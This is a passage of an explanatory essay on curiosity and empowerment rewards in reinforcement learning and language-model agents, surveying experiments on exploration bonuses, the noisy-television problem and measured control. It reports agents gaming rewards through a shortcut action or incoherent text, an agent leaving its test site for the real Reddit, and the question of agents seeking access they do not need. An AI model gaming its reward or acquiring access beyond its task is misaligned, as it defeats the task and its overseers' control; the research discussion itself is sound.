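A second experiment shows more clearly how such a reward can compensate for a learner's limitations. A simulated bird searched three corridors for a worm that it could see only when standing on it. Whenever the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird planned as if its current observation contained all the relevant information, so it kept expecting worms where it had found them before.

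When rewarded only for eating, the bird got stuck and ate about 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The bird ate 408.7 with the best reward, which gave most of its weight to actions the bird had not tried recently in its current position. It still had the same faulty model of where the worms were, but the reward kept it moving from corridor to corridor.

Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree. Eating and sex are more directly related to reproductive success than childhood play is, but all three only predict it. This claim is about why a reward exists, so an animal can still want play for its own sake.

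A reward can be useful without specifying the skills it produces. *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process* (Oudeyer and Smith, 2016) describes a four-legged robot that was placed on a baby's play mat and received a reward when its predictions improved. The robot typically learned to grasp one toy, then to bash another, and then to make sounds that an "adult" robot imitated. Nobody had programmed these skills as goals. Oudeyer and Smith suggest that a general drive like this could give a species skills that later evolve to serve other uses, including language.

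*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) demonstrated a serious limitation of searching for a good reward, using small simulated worlds with keys, doors and boxes. The search used two tasks to adjust how strongly an agent was drawn to new views and to picking up, dropping, opening or closing things. On a third task, not used in the search, agents with the selected reward averaged a success rate of 0.457 over training, against 0.004 for agents with only the task reward. A reward designed by hand around that task's key and locked door did better, at 0.768.

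Metoyer then retrained agents on one of the original tasks with an extra action that satisfied all their drives at once, without penalty. Their average success fell from 0.829 to 0.136 because they could collect the intrinsic reward without doing anything useful. The search had not favoured a reward that resisted this shortcut, since the shortcut wasn't available at the time. Natural selection has the same limitation. A taste for play that helped animals in the past could harm them in environments their ancestors never encountered.

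### When calculation can replace curiosity

These experiments make intrinsic rewards look almost necessary, but a common reply is that a mind can explore without being curious. It is easy to confuse exploring, having a drive to explore, and valuing exploration as an end in itself. An agent may need to explore to succeed at almost anything difficult, but that doesn't mean it needs a drive to explore or will come to value exploration for its own sake.

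Suppose a delivery robot always takes the same street. Trying another would add 10 minutes to one trip, with a one-in-five chance of finding a shortcut that saves 2 minutes on every later trip. The expected saving is 0.4 minutes per trip, so the detour is worthwhile if more than 25 trips remain after it. A robot rewarded only for short delivery times would try the new street early in its service but not near the end, while one also rewarded for novelty might still try it on its last day.

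Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, put this reasoning in general form. They define an agent's situation as where it is and everything it has observed. The value of information is then how much more reward the best possible learner can expect with those observations than it could in the same place without them. Unpredictable pictures on a television have no such value if watching them can't help the agent do anything.

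In one example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed it can eat. A nearby bush has a 10% chance of being a richer source of food, but getting there takes energy and time. If future meals matter enough, the best learner checks the bush, since it can stay there if the food is better and return to the weed permanently if it isn't. If the caterpillar cares mostly about its next meal, it stays on the weed. In either case, it needs no separate reward for curiosity.

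Lidayan and colleagues explain exploration bonuses as corrections for learners that don't make this calculation. The bird with the worms is such a learner. If it had remembered which corridors it had checked since its last meal, and used that memory to plan its search, it could have visited them in turn without any reward for novelty.

Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a full understanding of the world would do best by maximising its number of descendants. An agent without that understanding benefits from rewards for intermediate steps, such as eating or sex. The disagreement between the two sides is therefore narrower than it might seem, and concerns how well a particular agent can plan.

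Calculation is enough when the agent knows roughly what it might find, how likely that is and how long it will be able to use it. The robot choosing a street has this knowledge. But the possible sequences of actions and observations multiply so quickly that an exact calculation is feasible only for small problems. Open-ended learning agents also normally face discoveries whose uses nobody has thought of yet, and the value of these is hard to estimate.

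An agent may start training without a model of the world to plan with, and an intrinsic bonus can lead it to the experience it needs to build one. Training on the task reward alone, across many varied environments, can also teach an agent to explore if exploration tends to increase that reward.

### Skills that can be copied

A related argument about childhood is that robots might have no use for play if they can copy and share what they learn. A kitten has to learn to pounce for itself because its mother's brain can't be copied into its head and its genes can't hold everything she has learned. A robot cat could start with a copy of a trained network and need only minor adjustments to suit its new body. Robots could also pool their experience, so that each learned from the others' mistakes.

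Mallpress and Špinka built their model for animals, but it supports this argument. An agent that inherits most of its skill is like an animal born with much of its adult ability. In the version from the worked example, animals play very little if they start with more than 40 of the 100 points of ability. In the version for hunters, they play very little unless they start with none.

Play is also common in the model only if practising the real task is dangerous. In the worked example, play falls below 5% of free choices if the risk of death from foraging is less than 0.0003 per period. A program that its operators can restore from a backup risks much less than an animal does by practising the real task, unless its mistakes could wreck expensive equipment or hurt people. In those cases, a simulator offers a safer place to learn, as play does in the model.

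Copying means later agents don't have to relearn what the first agent learned, but the first agent still needs experience to learn from. Recordings of human behaviour, where they exist, can supply much of it. Copied skills are also most useful when the new situation resembles the old one. The argument is therefore strong for a fleet of robots doing the same job in similar places, and weaker for an agent that keeps taking on goals no person or earlier agent has pursued.

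An agent can also stop needing a novelty bonus once it can judge for itself what is worth learning. The bonus will then sometimes lead it to waste time. A designer can remove the bonus from the reward function, but the agent may keep any preference it acquired from the bonus.

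## Exploration bonuses tested in artificial agents

An agent trained with an exploration bonus may or may not keep a taste for novelty afterwards. Which is likelier depends partly on what the bonus rewards. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent receives at each step

total reward = task reward + η × bonus

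where η is the weight of the bonus. Designers can reduce η as training goes on. If they leave it high, the agent may keep returning to things it already understands and settle on behaviour that is worse for the task.

### Four kinds of bonus

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has been somewhere:

bonus = 1/√N

The bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has reached a state, including the current visit. It is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. A robot with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so in large environments programs estimate N from how a predictor's probability for an image changes after training on that image once more.

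Prediction error rewards surprise. The agent learns a world model, which assigns a probability p to each thing that could happen next, and the bonus is

bonus = −log₂ p(what happened)

The agent receives a bonus of 1 bit for an outcome with a probability of 1/2, and 4 bits for one with a probability of 1/16. Some versions instead base the bonus on the distance between the predicted and actual observations.

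Random network distillation uses two neural networks that receive the same observation. Designers give one of them random connections and never change them, so its output is meaningless but consistent. The other learns to reproduce that output:

bonus = (output of the learning network − output of the fixed network)²

As *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explains, the bonus is high for new states and falls as the learning network improves.

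Learning progress rewards improvement in the world model:

bonus = log₂ p(what happened, after learning from it) − log₂ p(what happened, before)

Suppose an agent presses a lever and a bell rings. If its model gave the bell a probability of 1/8 before the press and would give it 1/2 after learning from that press, the agent receives a bonus of 2 bits. It receives nothing once it can predict the bell perfectly. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) treats learning progress as an abstract target that researchers can only approximate. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes one approximation in a review of curious robots. It compares the model's current error with that of a copy that updates more slowly.

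The four bonuses behave alike when the world is predictable, but not when it is random.

| Bonus | A lever that always rings a bell | A screen that shows random images |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | Fades with every press | Fades if the program counts visits to the place, but not if it counts images and none repeats |
| Prediction error | Fades once the model predicts the bell | Does not fade |
| Random network | Fades with every press | Fades if the networks receive only the agent's position, but may persist if they receive the images |
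| Learning progress | Fades once the model predicts the bell | Close to zero once the model has learned how often each image appears |

Every bonus for the lever fades, much as the children Hutt studied lost interest in the red box once they knew what it could do. But animals' interest can also recover, as when young rats play more after a few hours alone. A visit count never goes down, so a bonus based on it never recovers for a familiar place.

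A count bonus also never reaches zero. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) reports that agents trained on video games with such a bonus seemed to "never stop exploring", and that different runs made progress at very different times. An agent trained on the bonus instead of the game reward scored well.

### The noisy television

A prediction-error bonus has a well-known flaw. If an agent comes across a television showing static, it can't predict the next image, so it keeps earning the bonus by watching. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, express this as a sum:

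average surprise = information gained about the world + randomness that no amount of learning removes

Only the first term shrinks as the agent learns. A screen that turns black or white at random gives the agent a bonus of 1 bit per frame indefinitely. A lever might give it 5 bits in total before its effect became predictable, and the screen would exceed that total after six frames.

In the maze simulations in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024), some agents rewarded for prediction errors went to walls that changed colour at random and found the correct exit less often. Agents rewarded for changes in their internal estimate of the situation were not distracted this way.

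*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) recommends rewarding the agent when its model improves, because watching static doesn't improve the model. In practice, the agent has to estimate that improvement from noisy data. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests how well different bonuses handle this noise on a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells always show the same picture, and the other half show random ones. After 35,000 steps, the test measures how well the agent's model predicts the predictable half.

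### An alarm and a display

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) show that several bonuses can favour randomness even when the agent already knows everything about it. They describe a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent chooses between two permanent modes. In inspection mode, it learns immediately whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then goes dark. In play mode, the display stays on and shows a digit that the agent controls with buttons and a colour that depends on a coin toss. The agent knows from the start how the digit and colour are determined, and it can hear the alarm in both modes.

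Inspection provides strictly more evidence than play mode. An agent that has inspected could toss its own coins to produce a record just like the one the display would have given it. But an agent that chose play mode can't work out what inspection would have shown, because however long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later.

A surprise bonus nevertheless favours play mode. At startup, the agent earns 2 bits on average from either choice. After that, it earns another bit each time the active display changes, because of the coin toss, but nothing from the dark display. Viteri and colleagues prove that the best policy for this bonus always skips inspection, however much the agent discounts future rewards.

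The count bonus has a similar effect because it is larger when observations are spread over several types. An agent collects a total bonus of about 39 if it receives the same observation 400 times, and about 74 if it receives four different observations 100 times each. The active display produces this variety, so every policy that maximises the count bonus skips inspection if the agent has at least 64 steps. A reward for control also favours play mode, because only the active display responds to the buttons.

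Rewards for changes in belief do better. Information gain gives the agent more reward the more the evidence reduces its uncertainty about which possible world it is in. With this reward, the agent chooses inspection over any finite period or with any discounting, but it is indifferent over unlimited time without discounting. An agent that never inspected would eventually hear the alarm if it was going to ring, and a long silence would make a later ring very unlikely, so both modes earn 2 bits in total.

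Some other measures of belief change fail in a different way, because they can reward an agent more for learning less in smaller steps. Suppose an agent can either learn four unknown yes-or-no facts at once or learn only three of them, one at a time. One bonus adds up how much the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations of answers changes. Learning all four facts together gives a bonus of 1.875, while learning three separately gives 1 each time, or 3 in total.

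Viteri and colleagues also prove that a bonus leads to real exploration under certain conditions. There must be finitely many possible worlds, and the agent must start by giving each of them some probability. The bonus must be the undiscounted sum of improvements in a score that rises on average whenever evidence changes the agent's beliefs. Information gain meets this last condition. Under these conditions, a policy that gathers strictly more evidence always receives a larger total bonus. The team also constructed a score that works for any set of worlds, but no general method can calculate it.

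These results apply to the best possible policy for each bonus. A real agent might try inspection early in training and learn from it before settling on the display. An agent that could switch modes, instead of making a permanent choice, might also learn the answer incidentally. But the alarm example shows that better training can't fix every bonus, because here it would make the agent more likely to ignore the useful evidence.

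### A simulated infant with toys

In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) tested an agent whose behaviour looked a lot like infant play. They put the agent, a sphere with a camera, in a simulated room ten metres square with one or two objects, such as cones and cylinders. It had no task and could turn, roll about and push any object within two metres.

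The agent's world model learned to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it. A separate "self-model" learned to predict how wrong the world model would be. The agent favoured actions for which the self-model predicted large errors.

At first, the agent mostly moved around, and its errors fell as it learned the effects of its own motion. Then it turned to the object, and its errors rose again because the effects of pushing are harder to learn. Eventually it had the object within reach in about 60% of frames, compared with less than 1% for an agent that acted at random. With two objects, a version that predicted its errors 40 steps ahead went on to bring the objects together and interact with both, but a version that predicted only five steps ahead did not.

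The agent also learned visual features useful for recognising shapes, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so or for gathering toys. A simple classifier using its visual system identified which of 16 shapes was in view 28.5% of the time, compared with 12.3% for one using the visual system of the agent that acted at random.

Haber and colleagues did not fully solve the problem of noise. If the agent presses an object straight into the floor, the object stays still regardless of the force, so the agent's world model can't infer the force from the images. An agent rewarded for its world model's errors could keep pressing indefinitely.

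Behaviours that emerge this way can also disappear. Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, found that curious agents discovered many behaviours, then lost them as the bonus came to reward newer ones. The team saved copies of the agents during training so it could reuse the lost behaviours as skills for other tasks.

### Curiosity rewards for language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. To improve a model's reasoning, developers train it on problems with checkable answers and reward correct ones. The model often settles too early on a few methods, so in 2025 and 2026 researchers tried several exploration bonuses to prevent this.

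Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, rewarded a model for answers that it had considered unlikely:

bonus = −(1/T) × the sum of log p(token) over the answer's T tokens

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token. The most unusual correct answers get the highest reward, and the wrong answers the model was most confident about get the lowest. Nonsense is also unlikely text, so Dai and colleagues limited the bonus to a fraction of the task reward to keep wrong answers from getting a high reward just for being strange.

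On four mathematics tests, the bonus raised the model's average accuracy from 48.2% to 50.6%. When the team kept the bonus at full weight throughout training, accuracy stayed at 48.2%. Reducing it gradually gave 48.7% or 49.7%, depending on the schedule. The team got the best result by using a strong bonus early in training and then cutting it abruptly. An earlier attempt to count visits failed because the method sorted most answers into the same few categories, even when their reasoning differed.

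In their survey of this research, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that bonuses based on token probabilities reward unusual wording as if it were useful exploration. A model can raise its novelty score by writing incoherent text. They also found no study that compared the bonuses on a shared benchmark, so it is hard to know which works best.

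A simple remedy is to reward novelty only when the answer is correct. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used a separate program to measure how similar each correct answer was to earlier answers to the same problem, and gave less similar ones a bigger bonus. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 47.1% to 51.1%. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 66.4% to 70.6%, which suggests that it had learned a wider range of solutions. Adding a second technique, which restarts hard problems from promising partial solutions, raised the two figures to 52.0% and 73.2%.

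These two experiments used small models, with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Larger models may gain less from the bonus, or may find more ways to earn it without reasoning any better.

### Practice that nobody marks

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, removed the reward altogether. Their experiment takes its name from work with rats by Hugh Blodgett and Edward Tolman. Rats that had wandered through a maze without finding food improved abruptly once the experimenters added it. They had evidently learned the layout without a reward, which Tolman called latent learning.

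In the language-model version, the model answered problems and nobody checked the answers. Training treated every answer as equally good and made the model more likely to repeat it. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 9.4% to 22.3% for one model with 8 billion parameters and from 49.0% to 52.0% for another with 7 billion. On some tests of operating a computer, however, this training made a model slightly worse.

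When Xiong and colleagues then added the usual reward, these models finished 0.4 to 3.1 points ahead of models that had received it throughout. The 3.1-point gain came mostly from five extra correct answers on two tests with only 30 and 40 problems, so it may be partly luck.

The comparison with rats is weak. A rat in a maze discovers where the passages lead, whereas the language model received no new facts because it trained only on its own answers. It probably became more consistent at things it could already do, such as finishing an answer in the expected form. The team's proof that the method works also assumes that the model's probabilities already shift towards better choices. The experiment shows that ungraded practice can improve performance, but the model did not explore anything outside itself.

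### Sampling or investigating

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that this objection applies to most curiosity rewards for language models. They argue that a bonus for unlikely answers makes a model vary what it writes, but doesn't make it find out how anything works. In their view, a curious agent should predict how its surroundings will respond, improve those predictions as it acts, choose actions because it expects to learn from them, and retain what it learns. If it is also open-ended, it should choose for itself what to investigate.

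An agent studying a new material could generate many hypotheses and test them in any order, which Amayuelas and colleagues call sampling. To investigate, it would work out what each hypothesis predicted, run the experiment whose result would best distinguish between the hypotheses, and use that result to choose the next experiment.

The WorldLLM system keeps a list of hypotheses in plain language, revises them after each observation and seeks out situations that those hypotheses predict badly. A version that used learning progress did worse, because progress was hard to estimate. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) also ties the reward to the agent's surroundings, by penalising actions whose results add nothing to what the agent knows.

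One objection to this strict definition is that language models already learn from what they read. If a model's input contains the results of ten experiments, it may predict the eleventh better, although its parameters haven't changed. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this in-context learning can count as updating a prediction, but reply that the model usually doesn't choose its actions in order to learn, and that it loses what it has learned when the text is no longer in its input.

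Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether in-context learning could supply a learning-progress bonus. Checking whether a world model has improved normally requires retraining it after each observation, which is slow. A quicker way is to hide one observation from the model's input and measure how much worse the model predicts what comes later.

The team proved that no bonus of this kind can measure information gain exactly in every environment. Knowing that a robot is standing at a door helps a model predict where the robot will be a second later, even if the model learns nothing new about the building. The bonus counts this help along with what the model actually learns about the building. The problem disappears when the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state, as when a scientist chooses among independent experiments. In those settings, the bonus approaches the true information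 gain as the sequence gets longer, and the team used it to train agents that chose informative data.

### What remains when the bonus is gone

The reward function scores an agent's behaviour during training. Afterwards, the agent runs the policy it learned and may never receive another score. Training with a novelty bonus could produce an agent with better skills but no interest in novelty. It could also produce an agent with a habit of exploring in circumstances like those of its training. Or the agent might want to explore for its own sake, and find new ways to do so when the old ones stop working.

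An agent's interest in exploring certain places could quite easily outlast the bonus that encouraged it. Many agents learn to estimate how much reward each situation will lead to. If training included a bonus, the estimates include it too, so the agent may keep visiting places that used to earn the bonus until further training corrects the estimates. In *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (2022), a simple agent learned to value the place where its curiosity arose, but not the places where it was satisfied, and took increasingly direct routes there. However, the designers had built the curiosity mechanism to work this way, and it was still running, so the result doesn't show that the interest would last without it.

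Other rewards teach an agent when to stop exploring. In the spirit of the optimal reward framework, *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) describes using a search procedure to develop a reward for agents looking for a hidden goal. The reward encouraged the agents to visit new places until they found the goal, and to go straight there afterwards. An agent trained with that reward would have less incentive to develop a general preference for novelty.

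To tell the three outcomes apart, experimenters could train a simulated courier with an exploration bonus in buildings where new things are always behind doors. They would then remove the bonus, stop all training and give the courier one last delivery in which every detour reduced its task reward. They would compare its behavior with that of an identical courier trained without the bonus.

If the first courier had only gained skills, it would go straight to the address. If it had a habit, it would open doors along the way, even to rooms it already knew. If it wanted novelty, it would ignore those doors and look for whatever now led somewhere new, such as a hatch in the ceiling. It should also accept a short detour more readily than a long one. The experimenters would have to make sure the courier knew this was its last delivery, since otherwise it might explore to prepare for later ones.

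Amayuelas and colleagues propose a related test for curiosity. When two actions are about equally useful for the task, a curious agent should prefer the more informative one, and this preference should disappear when experimenters remove the intrinsic signal. Its disappearance would show that the signal was driving the choice. For an agent whose bonus ended with training, the opposite result would be more revealing, because a preference that persisted without the signal would have to be part of the agent's policy.

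There is good evidence that training with an exploration bonus improves a model's skills. Dai et al. and Hu et al. measured accuracy on problems where novelty was no longer rewarded, and models trained with a bonus did better than models trained without one.

The evidence that agents learn a habit of exploring is mixed. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang et al., 2025) trained language models on records of many information-gathering tasks, and the models then explored effectively in tasks they had never seen. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2025) rewarded agents for their results over several attempts, so that exploring on an early attempt could help on a later one. These agents also adapted better to unfamiliar tasks. But exploring was still useful in both studies, so the agents may have explored only because it helped.

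*Look Before You Leap* (2026) comes closer to testing the lasting effects of an exploration reward. Agents trained partly with such a reward did better when they had time to explore before starting a task, while agents trained only on tasks often did worse. Because the experimenters provided the exploration phase, the result shows that the agents could explore well, but not whether they would have chosen to.

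*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) provides evidence that a language model's readiness to investigate what it finds is not a general habit. The readiness a model showed after training on one type of task did not carry over to a different type. Training on a narrow set of tasks also reduced the variety of the model's solutions.

None of the studies cited here tests whether a trained agent wants to explore for its own sake. Dai and colleagues came close to the right conditions by removing the bonus partway through training, but they then measured accuracy and output variety and didn't offer the model a choice between novelty and something else. Training also continued after the bonus was removed, with a reward only for correct answers. That would tend to remove any exploration that lowered accuracy, though an interest in exploring that didn't lower it might survive.

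Even a lasting desire for novelty would not be the same as valuing capability. The courier would value capability for its own sake if it gave up something to keep the key to a room it had already searched and had no reason to enter again. None of the four bonuses rewards that choice. Learning progress comes closest, but it rewards the agent for improving at a skill and stops once the agent has learned it.

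### Exploring or playing

By Hutt's distinction, these bonuses mostly produce exploration rather than play. They direct the agent towards whatever it has not yet seen or can't yet predict, and in a predictable world the bonuses shrink as the agent learns. Haber and colleagues' agent was closer to the child who looked intently at the red box than to the child who rang the bell on every lap of the room. It looked playful because it pushed toys about, but it chose its actions for the prediction errors they would produce and turned to harder things as its predictions improved.

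An agent with a prediction-error bonus resembles a playing animal in one respect. According to the "training for the unexpected" hypothesis, young animals deliberately get into situations that they handle badly, and the agent likewise seeks situations that it predicts badly. But a rat that loses its balance has to regain it, whereas the agent is rewarded for the error whether or not it recovers.

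Oddly, the agent's behaviour in the alarm machine is more like play when the bonus fails. In play mode, the agent presses buttons for as long as it runs, on a display it already understands, and learns nothing from the varied results. It repeats the activity without being given a task, and the activity has no further use. But the activity isn't a modified version of some serious behaviour, as Burghardt's third criterion requires, and the agent doesn't wait until it is free of more urgent needs. Because the choice of mode is permanent, it also gives up finding out the answer about the alarm to keep the display on.

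Unlike an exploration bonus, a bonus for play would have to reward familiar activities as well as new ones, be strongest when nothing urgent needs doing, and recover after a break, as a young rat's appetite for wrestling does.

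## Empowerment as a formal measure of capability, and how it has been tested

Empowerment measures what an agent could bring about from its present situation, whether or not the agent ever does it. It can therefore reward the courier for keeping the key to a room it has already searched, which none of the exploration bonuses would do. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), they describe it as a way to quantify the options that an organism has and can perceive.

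### Control in bits

The definition relies on mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose you toss a fair coin to decide whether to switch a lamp on or off. Someone who hasn't seen how it landed has 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp, as with any yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If the switch works, learning your choice removes all of their uncertainty, so the mutual information between your choice and the lamp is 1 bit. If the lamp comes on at random whatever you do, learning your choice doesn't reduce their uncertainty, and the mutual information is zero. If the switch does the opposite of what you chose one time in ten, the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

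In symbols, with A for the action and S for the state that follows,

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the state before anyone knows the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once they know it. For the faulty switch, H(S) is 1 bit and H(S | A) is 0.47 bits.

Empowerment applies the same idea to an agent's next n actions:

empowerment of state s = the maximum of I(next n actions; state after n steps), starting from s

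The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If you always left the lamp on, its state would never vary, and the mutual information would be zero. But you could still switch it off, so your empowerment over the lamp is 1 bit. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats empowerment as a property of the state, the environment and the available actions, not of the agent's policy.

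A television showing static can trap an agent that has a prediction-error bonus, but it adds nothing to empowerment. The picture varies a great deal, but no action affects it, so its entropy is the same whether or not the agent's actions are known, and the difference between the two is zero.

### Cells, keys and steps

In a world without randomness, the actions determine the outcome, so H(S | A) is zero. Empowerment is then log₂ N, where N is the number of different states the agent can reach.

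For example, a robot on a floor of square cells can move one cell north, south, east or west at each step, or stay where it is. From the middle of an open floor, one step can take it to any of five cells, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, which leaves three cells and 1.58 bits. At the dead end of a corridor, the robot can only stay or back out, so it has two cells and 1 bit. The table extends the count to two and three steps. In the fourth row, a locked door separates the end of the corridor from a large hall, and the robot has a key that opens it without using up a step.

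| Where the robot is | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |
| Corner of a large room | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 10 cells, 3.32 bits |
| Dead end of a long corridor | 2 cells, 1.00 bit | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 4 cells, 2.00 bits |
| The same dead end, with the key | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 7 cells, 2.81 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits |
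| Middle of a sealed room, 3 cells by 3 | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |

The key raises the robot's two-step empowerment from 1.58 to 2.81 bits, even before the robot opens the door. A robot rewarded for empowerment would have a reason to keep the key even if it had nothing to do in the hall.

A tool can raise a robot's empowerment without letting it reach any new places. Suppose the robot on the open floor carries a remote control that switches a lamp on or off, and pressing the button takes one step. In two steps it can now reach 18 different states instead of 13, because it can end in any of 13 cells with the lamp unchanged or any of 5 cells with the lamp switched. Its empowerment rises from 3.70 to 4.17 bits, whether or not the light is useful.

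How valuable a position or object is depends on n, the number of steps the robot looks ahead. The middle of the sealed room is better than the corridor with the key over one or two steps, but worse over three. A robot ten steps from the door has no use for the key if it looks only two steps ahead, but would have a reason to carry it if it looked twenty steps ahead.

The figure also depends on how large a difference must be to count. A robot arm can stop at infinitely many angles, so its designers have to decide how far apart two angles must be to count as different. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) suggests setting such a minimum difference, or assuming some sensor noise, to keep the number of bits finite.

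### Options the agent doesn't know about

*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control an environment allows from the control an agent believes it has, and both from what the agent can actually do. For example, a robot that has a key but has never noticed the door can't use either. The paper's main hypothesis is that exploring increases empowerment, because an agent that understands its surroundings better can control more of them.

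Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, apply this to children. An infant who learns how moving a stick moves the things it touches can later use the stick to pull in a toy that is out of reach. On this view, Hutt's two questions are linked, because a child finds out what they can do with an object by learning what the object does.

Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, apply empowerment to an agent's own models of the world. Their agents keep a library of reusable parts for building these models, and judge each part by how much it would expand their future ability to model and plan. In simulations, this helped agents transfer knowledge between tasks more than exploration did. This is probably the version of empowerment closest to valuing skill, because it concerns the agent's understanding rather than its possessions.

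### Agents trained to seek empowerment

*Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* cites pole balancing, an early success, as evidence that empowerment can guide an agent in a continuous world. A weak motor can barely lift a hanging pole, so its actions make little difference. When the pole is upright, a slight push either way decides where it ends up. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore swings the pole up and keeps it there, without any reward for balance.

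Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. The robot with five actions has almost 10 million possible sequences of ten steps, and an agent would have to repeat the calculation for every state it might visit.

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, avoid this by estimating empowerment from skills. A skill here is a way of behaving that responds to events, such as walking towards a wall and recovering from stumbles on the way. The agent carries out a randomly chosen skill, and a classifier predicts which one it was from the starting state and a later state. If the classifier is usually right, the skills must lead to recognisably different outcomes. With eight equally likely skills, for example, a classifier that was always right would show that the agent has at least 3 bits of empowerment. The true value may be higher, since the agent may not have learned every skill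 it could. A separate policy receives this estimate as its reward and learns to go where many skills are available.

Ji and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ant in a walled arena. The ant walked to the middle and stayed, and from there its skills took it in all directions. When the team counted only the position of a ball, the ant went to the ball instead and used its skills to kick the ball in different directions. A robot gripper likewise learned to wait behind a group of blocks that it could then knock about.

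The most complex test used Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fends off zombies. After a billion steps of training, the agent reached 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements in each session, while the best earlier agents without a task reward reached about 5.5. It collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. Early in training, it learned to build shelters out of plants and tables at night, when enemies appear. It also learned to dodge and kill enemies, because dying would end its control over the game. Agents rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft.

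In Crafter, Ji and colleagues measured empowerment by counting only changes to the agent's inventory, and an agent whose options consist of having different items will naturally collect items. The result therefore doesn't show that empowerment in general makes agents gather resources. They had good reason to leave out health, since including it could have let the agent gain empowerment from being able to harm itself. Still, the choice of what to count determined much of what the agent sought, just as it determined whether the ant went to the middle or to the ball.

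The ant's behaviour isn't much like play. The policy that seeks empowerment gets its reward for having options, whether or not it uses them, so it takes the ant to a spot with many options and stops. The ant runs about only when the training procedure switches it to one of its skills, whereas a young rat with a willing partner wrestles.

The reward favours capability regardless of how the agent uses it. It also doesn't fade with repetition, so the agent gets as much reward for being in the middle of the arena on its thousandth visit as on its first. But the agent may have learned only habits that happen to increase control in these settings. To find out whether it seeks control itself, experimenters would have to block the familiar ways of getting it and see whether the agent looks for others.

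### Measuring control in language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) used a related measure to evaluate agents that the researchers had not trained to seek empowerment. These agents read text and act by writing it, for example to operate a website. One predictor forecasts an agent's later observations from its current ones, and another also uses the agent's action. The more the action improves the forecast, the more influence the agent has. This measures the control an agent actually exercises, whereas empowerment in the original sense is the most control it could exercise.

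In a text version of the grid world, an agent shut in by fixed boxes had very little influence, an agent with an open route had more, and an agent surrounded by boxes it could push had the most. In a similar grid, agents told to reason step by step before acting scored 0.19 bits, compared with 0.01 for agents without that instruction.

Logging in to a website is much like picking up a key. Song and colleagues altered a shop's administration site so that agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid details and −0.094 for typing invalid ones. Mutual information can't be negative, so the minus sign comes from the approximation. Song and colleagues suggest using such jumps to detect when an agent gains access to something important, without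 listing every case in advance.

The empowerment measure correlated closely with performance on three of four kinds of website, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. It didn't on the fourth, a shopping site, perhaps because the tasks there depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigation. The measure also gave misleadingly high scores in two other cases. One model often left the test site for the real Reddit, which raised its score while it failed its tasks. In a customer-service test, the smaller models made up invalid commands, and the variety of error messages they received raised their scores without giving them more control.

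These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents, but the measure would have the same weaknesses with better agents. More options are also not always better. Song and colleagues note that one strong job offer can help more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones.

The agents logged in because their tasks required it, so none of this shows that they wanted control. An agent would show a preference for access if it logged in when its task didn't call for it, or kept a password it no longer needed.

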